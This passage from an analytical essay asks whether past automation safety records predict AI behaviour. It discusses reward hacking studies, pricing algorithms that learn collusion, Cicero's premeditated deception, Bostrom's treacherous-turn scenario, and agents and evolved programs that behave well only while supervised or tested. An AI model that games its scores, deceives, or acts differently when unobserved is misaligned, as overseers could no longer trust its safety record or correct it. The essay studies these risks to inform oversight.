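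The broadest study of general models is *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended, such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota. Every frontier model they tested did so at least some of the time in most settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding problems. Telling models not to exploit a particular flaw greatly reduced the gaming but didn't eliminate it.

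A more skeptical review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds that the evidence on reward hacking supports only a "weakly plausible" judgment. It relies mainly on two studies with artificial conditions, and in one of them models tampered with their own reward less than 1% of the time. That rating seems right for tampering but too low for ordinary gaming, because developers now run into gaming without trying to provoke it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) and *Maco-RL* (2026) both describe coding agents that found and used the published fix for a bug instead of fixing it themselves. None of these results comes close to a catastrophe. They are evidence that strong search finds loopholes, but they provide little evidence about how much harm a loophole can do.

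### How many tries does it take?

Suppose a scoring function has a flaw, and one candidate in a million exploits it. Suppose also that such a candidate outscores all the intended solutions, so the search keeps it. If the candidates are independent, the chance that *N* tries include at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

Usually, though, an assessor knows only that a search has found no exploit and wants to know whether one exists. The last column below shows the probability that the flaw exists after a search finds nothing, assuming a 50% chance beforehand.

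| Tries | Chance of finding the flaw, if it exists | Chance that it exists, if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | just under 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 27% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | less than 0.01% |

A thousand tries without a failure are almost no evidence of safety, because they would very probably have turned out the same even if the score were flawed. A clean record from weak search is therefore little evidence of how strong search would turn out on the same flawed score. Trading bots with fixed rules may have made very few tries in this sense over decades, however many orders they sent, because they kept repeating the same few strategies.

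The assumption of independence fails in real searches because most candidates are modified versions of earlier ones. An exploit can therefore be easier to find if each step toward it raises the score a little, but the search may never reach it if the intermediate steps don't raise the score. Thompson's earlier experiments failed because the score registered only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so partial progress didn't count. A search can also get stuck on an exploit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports agents that settled on a rewarding strategy before they had come across the safe one, and further training didn't correct them.

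Candidates from a language model aren't random guesses either. One AlphaEvolve job described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested about 2,500 designs. If one in a million designs exploited a flaw, a random sample of that size would include one about 0.25% of the time. Yet *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in mathematical problems. Either those loopholes were much more common than one in a million, or the language models were good at proposing candidates that exploited them. In both cases, the table's figures understate the risk for systems like this.

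Hide-and-seek games aren't independent tries, so they can't test the formula, but they show how long a search can look harmless. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, none of the four strategies that emerged in the first 110 million or so games surprised the researchers. A team that stopped there would not have seen box surfing.

The arithmetic also gives some support to the view that the safety record carries over, because a developer can search hard for flaws before release. *MiMo-V2.6* describes doing this with a "hack agent" that probes training environments for leaks. If ten million well-aimed tries find nothing, that is good evidence about the score and environment they covered, but not necessarily about a different market or a later version of the score.

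### Would such agents fail before doing harm?

Narayanan and Kapoor know about the boat race but don't find it very worrying. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call reinforcement learning on a single long-term objective notorious for this kind of failure, but they expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings. They argue that organizations try systems out on less important jobs first, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would never be given a more important job. Learning by trial and error is also slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

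Many of the cases support them. A sorting program that returns an empty list is useless, and so is a racing boat that never finishes. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 project in which Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious because the problem should have been hard. The software was applying so much force that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded it as zero.

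But Feldt's controller was both ineffective and dangerous. On a real carrier it might have torn the aircraft apart, so safety depended on somebody checking it. Checks work best when they differ from the score in ways the search hasn't already exploited. GPT-5.5's shortcut included a working routine for inputs that didn't match the known test, so some extra tests would have missed it. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that evolved to behave differently when they were being tested.

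The reply is weakest when an exploit benefits the owner and harms someone else. A trading agent's profit is what the firm wants, whereas the boat's score was a poor stand-in for what OpenAI wanted. If the agent learned to make money by setting off panic selling, it would pass the firm's performance tests. Learned collusion between pricing programs would be similar. Only a regulator, or a firm that measures its effect on others, would see a failure. The gaming studies mostly measure cheating against the person who set the task, so they don't show how often exploits benefit the owner at other people's expense.

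Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most exploits, then. Whether they are right about the harmful ones depends on who bears the cost.

### When limits on actions contain the search

Aguirre would reply that a narrow system can produce surprising results but stays predictable in scope. The evidence partly supports this. The hide-and-seek agents didn't move on to a different kind of task, and OpenAI found that their skill with boxes helped them only modestly in learning other tasks. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project, told Quanta Magazine it was hard to imagine a Go agent "jumping out of the game".

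A student competition at the University of Texas in 1997 shows where the distinction runs into trouble. The game was five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, and one entry was an evolved neural network. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, the network won many games by immediately playing an absurdly distant square. Its opponents' programs expanded their picture of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The network had never done anything except name a square, so its actions stayed within scope, but their effects reached the other programs' memory. *A system can be predictable in what it outputs and unpredictable in what those outputs do.*

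The internal connections in Thompson's chip ran in one direction only, so no configuration could damage it. Thompson could therefore let evolution try anything without checking the candidates first. This limit contained the search because it applied to every possible string of 1,800 bits, including those for circuits no engineer would have drawn.

A market is harder to contain. Even an agent that can only buy, sell or wait once a second has 3⁶⁰ possible sequences in a minute, or about 4 × 10²⁸, and no rulebook lists how other traders will respond to each one. A cap on the size of a single order doesn't contain this search, because the agent can send many small orders. A cap on the agent's total position, enforced outside the agent, works better because it applies to any sequence the agent finds, though it doesn't limit how other traders react.

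The scoring function also needs protection. AlphaEvolve can't edit the function that scores its programs, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that the programs sometimes got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data.

Mathematical proof is better suited to open-ended search. The search can take any route, however strange, because a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says that a reliable evaluator gives a "strong epistemic warrant" for what the search finds, but that the method works only in fields that have such an evaluator. Trading firms have no comparable way to confirm that a strategy is harmless to the rest of the market.

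## Checking for adaptation in service

We can add up a system's hours in service only if the system stayed the same throughout. A quoting bot with fixed rules runs the same program on its thousandth day as on its first, so a thousand days without incident are all evidence about that program. But if an agent changes its behavior with experience, last year's days without incident are evidence about an earlier version of it, and the number of days doesn't measure how much it has changed since.

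### The X-15

Adaptive machines aren't entirely new. The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, reached altitudes where the air is so thin that moving the tail surfaces does almost nothing. As the plane descended, the air thickened quickly, and a tail movement that had almost no effect a minute earlier could throw the plane around.

One of the three X-15s had a control system that found its own gains instead of looking them up in a table. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised the gain until the controls began to tremble slightly, a sign that the system was on the verge of instability. It monitored the tremble and lowered the gain whenever the tremble exceeded a preset level. The system adapted only three gains, for pitch, roll and yaw, so its adaptation was far simpler than a neural network's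 learning.

The adaptive control system worked well. The engineers didn't need precise knowledge of the airplane's aerodynamics in advance, and a pilot rated this X-15 vastly superior to the fixed-gain ones above the atmosphere and during reentry. But the system also hid faults. NASA counted ten component failures over 65 flights, and the pilots noticed only one, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for the failed components.

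Major Michael Adams piloted the last of those flights on November 15, 1967. About a minute after launch, a motor in an onboard experiment began to arc and disturbed the electrical system. NASA's *Michael J. Adams* describes how the airplane drifted off its heading as it climbed to 266,000 feet. The ground controllers, who had no display of the heading, told Adams he was in "real good shape". The X-15 then went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but still high enough for Adams to have a good chance of landing. At that point the adaptive system began to swing the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. Seventeen seconds later the airplane started to break up, and Adams was killed.

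The gain should have fallen as the air thickened. According to NASA's 1971 report, the system was commanding faster movements than the tail could make. The resulting large signals masked the small tremble the system used to set its gain, so the gain stayed too high and the oscillation sustained itself. Engineers had recognized early in development that the tail couldn't keep up with large commands.

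The accident board blamed the drift on distraction, misread instruments and possible vertigo, and the breakup on the adaptive system. A later NASA review, Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, puts more weight on the electrical fault and on ground control, which could have called off the flight. It also concludes that the oscillation probably wouldn't have happened if Adams had switched off the adaptive system when he took manual control.

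The good record before the crash covered only about 13 hours, since it consisted of 65 flights and an average X-15 flight lasted about 12 minutes. NASA's reliability models predicted 100,000 hours between functional failures of the adaptive electronics, but such figures measure how often parts stop working, and the deadly oscillation didn't require any part of the adaptive system to break.

The crash doesn't show that adaptive control is too dangerous to use. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive control. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that the control system planned for the Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15's design. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky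 reproduce the accident in simulation and use decades of later theory to offer a "provably correct" design. Such proofs rely on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and a trading agent has no equally reliable model of its market.

### Frozen, retrained and continuously learning systems

Developers can train a system once and then freeze its weights, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. They can also retrain it periodically, for example every month on recent data, and freeze it in between, or let it update its weights continuously while it works.

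| | What stays the same | What a year without accidents is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The weights | The system now running, in similar conditions |
| Retrained monthly | The training procedure | The procedure, tried twelve times; the current version has at most a month |
| Continuously learning | The rule for updating the weights | How that rule responded to one year's experience |

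The firm's record is still useful after retraining, but as evidence about its retraining procedure. Suppose the firm has retrained its agent every month for five years and none of the sixty versions has caused a serious loss. If one retraining in twenty produced a dangerous version, the chance of sixty good versions would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the firm can be fairly confident that dangerous versions are rarer than that. If one in a hundred were dangerous, the chance would be 55%, so the firm can't rule that rate out. These calculations assume that the retrainings are independent and that a dangerous version would cause a serious loss within its month of service, which a version that is dangerous only in a crash might not do.

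Continuous learning is the hardest case because there is no fixed version of the system whose safety record can be counted. The same updating rule can produce a cautious trading agent after a calm year and a reckless one after a year in which risky trades happened to make money.

An AI agent can adapt in service even if its weights are frozen. For example, the software around a language model might save notes on what worked and feed them back to the model the next day. An assessor therefore has to find out what the whole system stores.

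### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

When several systems that keep learning share a market, each one's behavior depends on what the others have learned. The best-known evidence is an experiment with pricing programs, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

Two simulated firms sold competing products, and each used a program that chose one of 15 prices in every period. The programs remembered only the two prices from the period before, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, a program stored an estimate, Q, of the present and future profit that the price would bring. That makes 3,375 numbers. After each period the program corrected one of them:

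new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this period + δ × best Q in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the newest experience. The value of profit one period later, relative to profit now, is δ, here 0.95. For example, with an α of 0.15, an old estimate of 5.0, a profit of 0.3 and a best Q of 5.2 in the new situation, the new estimate is about 5.04. The programs picked prices at random at first, then gradually experimented less and more often chose the price with the highest Q.

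Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate. Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit of competing firms and 100% is the profit of a monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, the average ended up between 70% and 90%.

When one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both prices gradually went back up. This punishment makes undercutting unprofitable in the long run, which suggests that prices weren't high just because the programs were bad at competing. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that later punishment counted for little in the programs' calculations, the figure dropped to 16%.

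Another of their tests shows how quickly a record can go out of date. They took programs whose behavior had stabilized with one partner and paired them with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took. Someone who inspected the programs just after the switch would have seen nearly normal competition.

### Is the laboratory too simple?

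With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if a firm changes its price every five minutes. The market was also unrealistically simple, with two firms, steady demand and the same kind of algorithm on both sides. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They found that prices began to rise long before the programs had settled, and that uncertain demand weakened the collusion without ending it. A competitor that entered and left at random weakened it more, reducing the profit gain to below 60%.

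Time is less of an obstacle in finance. At one period per second, 850,000 periods take less than ten days, though Calvano and colleagues warn that their model can't be applied to financial markets as it stands.

Later work has weakened the objection about slow learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let language models set prices in a similar simulated market, and the models reached high prices within a few hundred periods. The models had already been through long training on text. Small changes to the wording of their instructions changed how high prices went, so high pricing isn't a fixed property of learning agents.

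Theorists disagree about how general the effect is. In some models, better predictions of demand make undercutting a rival more tempting, which would make collusion harder to sustain. In others, prices can rise because the algorithms make similar mistakes, even if none of them punishes a rival for undercutting.

### German gas stations

Germany provides evidence from a real market. Pricing software that its makers describe as AI became widely available to gas stations there in 2017, and stations must report every price change to a public database. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses this data to compare stations that had adopted the software with stations that hadn't.

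Stations don't announce that they have adopted such software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behavior. For each station, they measured how often it changed its price in a day, how large the changes were and how fast it responded to a rival. They looked for the week when each measure shifted most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

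A station that adopts new software may also differ from others in ways such as having a better manager. To account for this, the researchers used differences in how widely each brand had adopted the software, since a brand's decision shouldn't depend on one station's manager.

In areas with two stations, margins rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents per liter, when both adopted the software, but didn't change when only one did. Stations with no competitor in their ZIP code saw no significant increase. Better demand prediction alone can't easily explain this, because a lone station would benefit from it too. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarize a later version of the study in an article with the same title. That version used slightly different measures and found fewer adopters, about 20%, but margins still rose by almost 40% where every station adopted.

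The margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues read the delay as a sign that the programs were learning. If so, an assessor who reviewed the software after ten months would have found no effect on prices and might have approved it on that record.

Nobody outside the companies knows which algorithm each station in the study ran, or whether two neighbors used the same supplier. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the companies. Still, the pattern fits the laboratory results fairly well, including how stations in fully automated markets responded to a price cut by immediately cutting their own prices.

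### Trading agents that hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar experiment in a simulated market, where a few traders know what an asset is worth. If they buy aggressively when it is cheap, the price rises and their advantage disappears. They would earn more as a group if they all traded less aggressively, but each can gain by taking a bigger share. The traders used the same kind of learning as Calvano's programs, and they learned to hold back in two ways.

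In quiet markets, where agents can infer a lot about each other's trading from the price, they learned to trade gently and to turn aggressive if the price moved too far from its expected level. As with the pricing programs, the threat of punishment kept the agents from deviating.

This can't work in noisy markets, because nobody can tell whether a rival or random trading moved the price. The agents still earned more than competing traders would, through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive strategies have the most variable results, so they are the most likely to have a run of bad luck. An agent that drops a strategy after bad luck stops collecting evidence about it, so it may never learn that the strategy was good. After good luck, it keeps using the strategy until the luck averages out. Over time the agents discard the aggressive strategies, and each earns more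 because the others trade less aggressively.

The columnist Aaron Brown objects to calling this collusion, asking in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) how there can be secret agreements without agreements. His complaint about the word is fair and may matter in court, but other investors lose the same money whatever we call it. A bigger weakness of the study is that the agents all ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and they present their results as a proof of concept. Goldstein argues in a Wharton interview, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, that regulators should study how the algorithms in a market affect one another's learning, as well as whether they are built alike.

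The harm here is higher prices and less efficient markets, which is far from a catastrophe, but it matters because each agent could still have a spotless record of its own. Six years of a rule-based bot trading among other bots gives the firm little evidence of what a learning agent will do among other learning agents.

### Malware that adjusts to its target

The old worms used a fixed set of exploits, so a defense that stopped one copy usually stopped them all. Security researchers have since described less uniform malware. In 2025, a team at New York University built a laboratory prototype of ransomware that used a language model to fit the attack to each machine, and Google's threat analysts reported malware, some of it still experimental, that queried a language model while running. In January 2026, the security company Check Point described VoidLink, a set of attack tools that checks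 what kind of system and security software it has encountered and adjusts how cautiously it operates.

Malware can adjust to its target without learning from experience. VoidLink chooses among responses that its makers prepared. A language model can write something new for each machine, but the malware doesn't necessarily get better from one victim to the next. A worm that did improve this way would be fully adaptive, and we could infer very little about it from the record of Slammer.

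Even tailored malware makes part of the old safety record a less reliable guide, because defenses that recognize a known file work less well when every copy is different. Patches hold up better because fixing a flaw stops every variant that relies on it.

The attacks defenders have met in practice so far look more like the old ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents in November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is good evidence for continuity, and more recent than the laboratory prototypes, but it covers only detected attacks, most of which had a person in charge. Cheaper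 attacks also raise the total damage, even if each one is familiar.

### Freezing the system or agreeing on changes in advance

The simplest way to keep a safety record valid is to freeze the system. The firm can train its agent, test it, freeze its weights, and then clear any stored notes at the end of each day. Every hour in service then counts toward the record of the same agent.

Freezing a system can make it worse at handling changing conditions. The fixed-gain X-15s were harder to fly in the conditions that varied most. A frozen trading agent will gradually fall behind a changing market, and its record will also become less useful as the conditions in which it was earned disappear.

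US regulation of medical devices offers a compromise. Normally a manufacturer needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

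Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanner models, as long as it still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not cover using the program to look for tumors.

A plan for the trading agent could allow monthly retraining on recent data but no new order types, higher limits or new markets. Each version would have to pass the same tests as the first, and the firm would keep the previous version ready in case it had to switch back. Given the evidence on collusion, the firm could also test the agent by having it trade against other learning agents for a long time. Clark and Ershov propose a similar test for regulators, who could run pricing algorithms through simulated markets and flag any that keep prices high by punishing price cuts.

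Such plans work much better for retrained systems than for continuously learning ones. A manufacturer can test a new version before release, but a continuous learner changes between tests, so the firm has to rely more on limits outside the agent, such as the position cap.

### Signs of adaptation nobody announced

A system may change without its owner knowing, perhaps because a supplier updated the model or an engineer left a learning setting switched on. The easiest check is to give the system the same recorded inputs every week. If the system is frozen and its software has no random element, the outputs should be identical each time. If the software has a random element, the owner can repeat each input many times and compare the average outputs from week to week.

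An outsider who can't run such a test can look for sudden shifts in behavior, as Assad and colleagues did with the gas stations. A single shift is weak evidence of adaptation, because a trading agent also trades differently when the market changes. The evidence is stronger if the agent starts to respond differently to the *same* conditions, or if several aspects of its behavior change within a few weeks. The results depend on the choice of measures, which is probably one reason the two versions of the German study counted different numbers of adopters.

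It also works badly for slow changes. An agent that becomes slightly more aggressive every day may never show a clear break. The firm could keep a frozen copy of the agent from its first day, feed it the same market data as the live agent, and track how often their decisions differ. If they differ on 1% of orders after a year, the early record still mostly applies to the live agent, unless the differences are concentrated in the most dangerous moments. A 40% difference would make it mostly a record of a different agent.

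The X-15's hidden faults are a reason to monitor an adaptive system's adjustments as well as its results. Such a system can keep its performance steady while compensating for more and more faults. If the agent's profits stay flat but its weights change faster every month, the firm should find out why before counting those months in the safety record.

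## Checking for strategic competence

Suppose the firm's trading agent has worked under full supervision for 1,000 days without breaking a rule. The firm can't tell from this record whether the agent follows the rules everywhere or only where a supervisor would catch a violation, because both kinds of agent would produce the same 1,000 clean days.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes this precise. Call an agent "conditional" if it behaves well only under supervision. Then

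new odds that the agent is conditional = old odds × P(record | conditional) ÷ P(record | reliable)

Both probabilities are 1 here, so the odds don't change. If the firm started with a 10% suspicion, its suspicion should still be 10% after 1,000 clean days, or after 10,000. But 1,000 clean days are strong evidence against carelessness, since an agent that broke a rule at random on 1% of days would have only a 0.004% chance of such a record.

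Strategic competence could make an agent's behavior depend on oversight, because an agent that predicts how its overseers will respond can act differently when they can't respond. This threatens the argument from past automation more directly than open-ended search or adaptivity does. Those features mean that the old record describes something different, whereas strategic competence can make a record uninformative even when it comes from the same version of the same system in the same market.

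### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of this worry is a story told by Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems run trains, cars, robots and military vehicles. They mostly work, but sometimes a driverless truck crashes or a drone fires at civilians.
2. Investigators blame errors of judgment by the AI. Some people call for tighter regulation, others for smarter systems, and development continues.
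3. Smarter cars have fewer accidents, and more precise military robots do less collateral damage. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.
4. Meanwhile, researchers test a general AI that can improve itself. They keep it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where its behavior inspires more confidence as its intelligence increases.
5. Anyone who still objects has a weak hand. Earlier alarms about automation were false, the trend is clear, and large industries and many careers depend on going ahead.
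6. The researchers release the AI, and it destroys us.

The people in the story have accurate data, but they mistakenly extend the trend past the point where it reverses. As Bostrom puts it, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A weak system mostly does harm by making mistakes, so it does less harm as it improves. But a very capable system with the wrong goal does harm by achieving that goal. It has a reason to cooperate only while people can still stop it, and the treacherous turn is the point when it stops cooperating.

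A treacherous turn can happen even if the AI never planned to survive and strike later. An AI might accept being shut down if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even deliberately malfunction in a way that led engineers to trust the successor more. A turn can also happen without any deception at the start. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might do good work for years because that is the best method it has, until it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain.

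### Why narrow systems need a separate argument

In Bostrom's story, driverless cars and military robots get safer, as airliners did, and never turn against people. The AI that does is general and can improve itself, so a defender of narrow AI could accept the whole story and still want the safe harbor for narrow AI.

I think a narrow system can be conditional only if it receives some information correlated with supervision, its score or chance of surviving selection depended on what supervisors did, and it has some action that brings better results when nobody is watching. None of this requires ambition or knowledge of the wider world. An autopilot doesn't meet these conditions, because it reads altitude and airspeed, and its control law has no term for inspectors.

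The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists similar conditions for deception: capability, incentive and an external trigger. It says that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when triggered. That seems too strong, but the list is useful because an assessor can look for each condition.

### Programs that mislead their opponents

Narrow programs can mislead people. Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffs because of the arithmetic of betting. Suppose a pot holds 100 chips and a player bets 100 more. The opponent must put in 100 for a chance to win 200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can safely fold, and if the player bluffs more often, the opponent profits by calling.

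Facebook AI (2019) explains that Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself. Before it acts, it calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balances those choices so that opponents can't tell from them what it holds, and then plays the hand it has. It also allows for opponents changing their strategies later in the hand. If each chip had been worth a dollar, it would have won about $5 a hand over 12 days and 10,000 hands against professionals. But it doesn't adjust to the habits of particular opponents, and its calculations include only the players at the table.

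Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero infers the other players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations. According to Meta AI, Cicero predicts what the other players will probably do, bases a plan on those predictions, and uses the plan to steer the language model that writes its messages.

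Meta tried to make Cicero "largely honest and helpful". For their survey *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) went through game transcripts and found that Cicero broke promises anyway. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Because the deal with Germany came first, Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than truth, so they can call Cicero deceptive without claiming that it has beliefs.

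They also mention that after a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That sounds to me more like imitation of human chat than a plan. A later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), found Cicero less deceptive and less persuasive than human players, who could reliably tell which player was Cicero.

Cicero misled other players, but its task gave it no reason to mislead Meta. Park and colleagues could find the broken promises by reading the logs, and hiding them there would not have helped Cicero in the game. These programs show that an AI can be skilled at misleading opponents and still hide nothing from auditors, as long as the auditors aren't in the game.

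### When the overseer is part of the task

In some jobs, the overseers *are* part of the game the AI is trained to play. Market surveillance software looks for suspicious patterns, such as large orders that a trader repeatedly cancels before anyone can accept them. Suppose a trading firm trains its agent on profit minus any fines. Because the fines apply only to manipulation the software catches, training can reward the agent either for giving up manipulation or for manipulating prices in ways the software misses.

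Cybersecurity is an even clearer case. A program trained to break into networks unnoticed has to learn which actions set off alarms, and its operators may use the same alarms to supervise it. The attack toolkit VoidLink already does something similar, using responses that people prepared in advance to adjust how cautiously it acts based on the security software it finds.

| System | Whose responses affect its success | Are its overseers among them? |
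|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Almost nobody's | No |
| Pluribus | Other poker players' | No |
| Cicero | Other Diplomacy players' | No |
| Trading agent scored on profit minus fines | Other traders' and market surveillance's | Yes |
| Program trained to break into networks unnoticed | Network defenders' | Yes, if its operators use similar monitoring |

We can't tell from the label "narrow" whether a system is strategically competent. A system whose only subject is markets can still contain a lot of information about the people who police them.

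There is little evidence yet from real trading. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) calls some AI a "discontinuity" from earlier models because it can keep learning from new data and make decisions autonomously. It reports that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. In a passage quoted by Treasury Today, it warns that models might learn that market stress raises their profits and then act to make stress more likely.

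Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Bank was testing for AI risks, with a focus on herding, in which many firms sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. Herding is dangerous, but it doesn't require any agent to predict its supervisors, so good results on that test would be little evidence about whether agents learn to avoid surveillance.

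### An algorithm that learned to manipulate prices

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, asked whether a program could discover manipulation when its builder had no such strategy in mind. Mizuta simulated a market for one stock with 900 simple traders, each weighing the stock's underlying value, the recent price trend and random noise.

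The program could act at 800 moments, each time buying one share, selling one share or doing nothing, so a strategy was a list of 800 actions. A genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection, started with 10,000 random lists and scored each by its profit. It kept the best 400, filled many of the other places with combinations of those, and made random changes to everything outside the top 400. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, which took 15 million simulated markets.

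With the winning list, the program bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. The other traders' trend-following rules then made them buy too, so the price kept rising even after the program had mostly stopped buying. The program later sold its shares at the higher price. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which Mizuta calls market manipulation.

Mizuta also ran the search in a market where the program's trades couldn't move the price, as in a replay of recorded market data. This time the program tended to buy because the price was below the stock's underlying value. Manipulation can't be profitable in a replay, so a search run on one can't find it.

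The experiment shows little more than that the result is possible. Mizuta ran the whole search once. The simulated traders used the same random numbers every time, so the winning list was tailored to a single market and would be useless in another. The simulation also had no regulator, so we can't tell whether the program would have learned to avoid one.

Still, I think it shows how the non-deceptive version of Bostrom's turn could happen in a narrow system. An agent with too little money to move prices gains nothing from manipulation, so a small trial will look clean. If the firm then gives a learning agent a hundred times as much money, manipulation may become profitable. The agent's goal hasn't changed and it has concealed nothing, but its clean record came from a trial in which it had nothing to gain from manipulation.

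### Test-dependent behavior without foresight

The winning list in Mizuta's market was only a list, so it couldn't predict anything. The search used trial and error to find how the other traders would react. Trial and error can also produce behavior that depends on whether a system is being tested, and one of the best examples involves tiny programs that can do little except copy themselves.

Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, who studies digital evolution, wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds should have stayed flat, but after a while they began to rise.

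Ofria found that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. The programs had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves, so they looked harmless in the test and sped up afterward. Ofria made the test inputs random, like those in the real environment. This helped, but some programs now performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and if it passed, half of its copies could run fast in the real environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the real environment and removing any program that was outpacing its ancestors.

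No program in this experiment had a concept of a test. Ofria's filter removed the fast copiers it could detect, so only those it couldn't detect remained. A firm does something similar if it trains many trading agents, discards those that set off its surveillance software, and trains more from the rest.

Small learning agents do this too. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) put agents on a grid where they earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one point per step. A shortcut crossed a forbidden tile. Agents that stepped on it lost 30 points if a supervisor was present and none otherwise, and they could see whether the supervisor was there. Both learning methods tested produced agents that took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. This is hardly surprising, since the shortcut then earned a higher score, and Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test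 can seem unfair. But real scoring systems often have the same flaw, because people can only penalize what they see.

Leike and colleagues compare this with the diesel emissions scandal, in which some cars behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. The record of older machines therefore includes at least one famous case of test-dependent behavior. Engineers deliberately programmed the cars to do this, so an investigator could look for a guilty person or a suspicious line of code, but there may be neither when a learned system behaves differently during tests.

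Not every failure on such a test is strategic. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* repeated the supervisor test with four language models, without telling them the rules. The models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, so their bad behavior was not conditional on supervision. In another test, of whether agents let people interrupt them, one model got an excellent score by accident because it mistook the tile that would shut it down for an item to collect and walked into it. In 2026, general-purpose agents also broke rules and misled people during security tests. But those agents had learned about people, computers and testing from broad training, so the incidents don't establish what a system trained for one task would do.

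### Does this rule out learning from experience?

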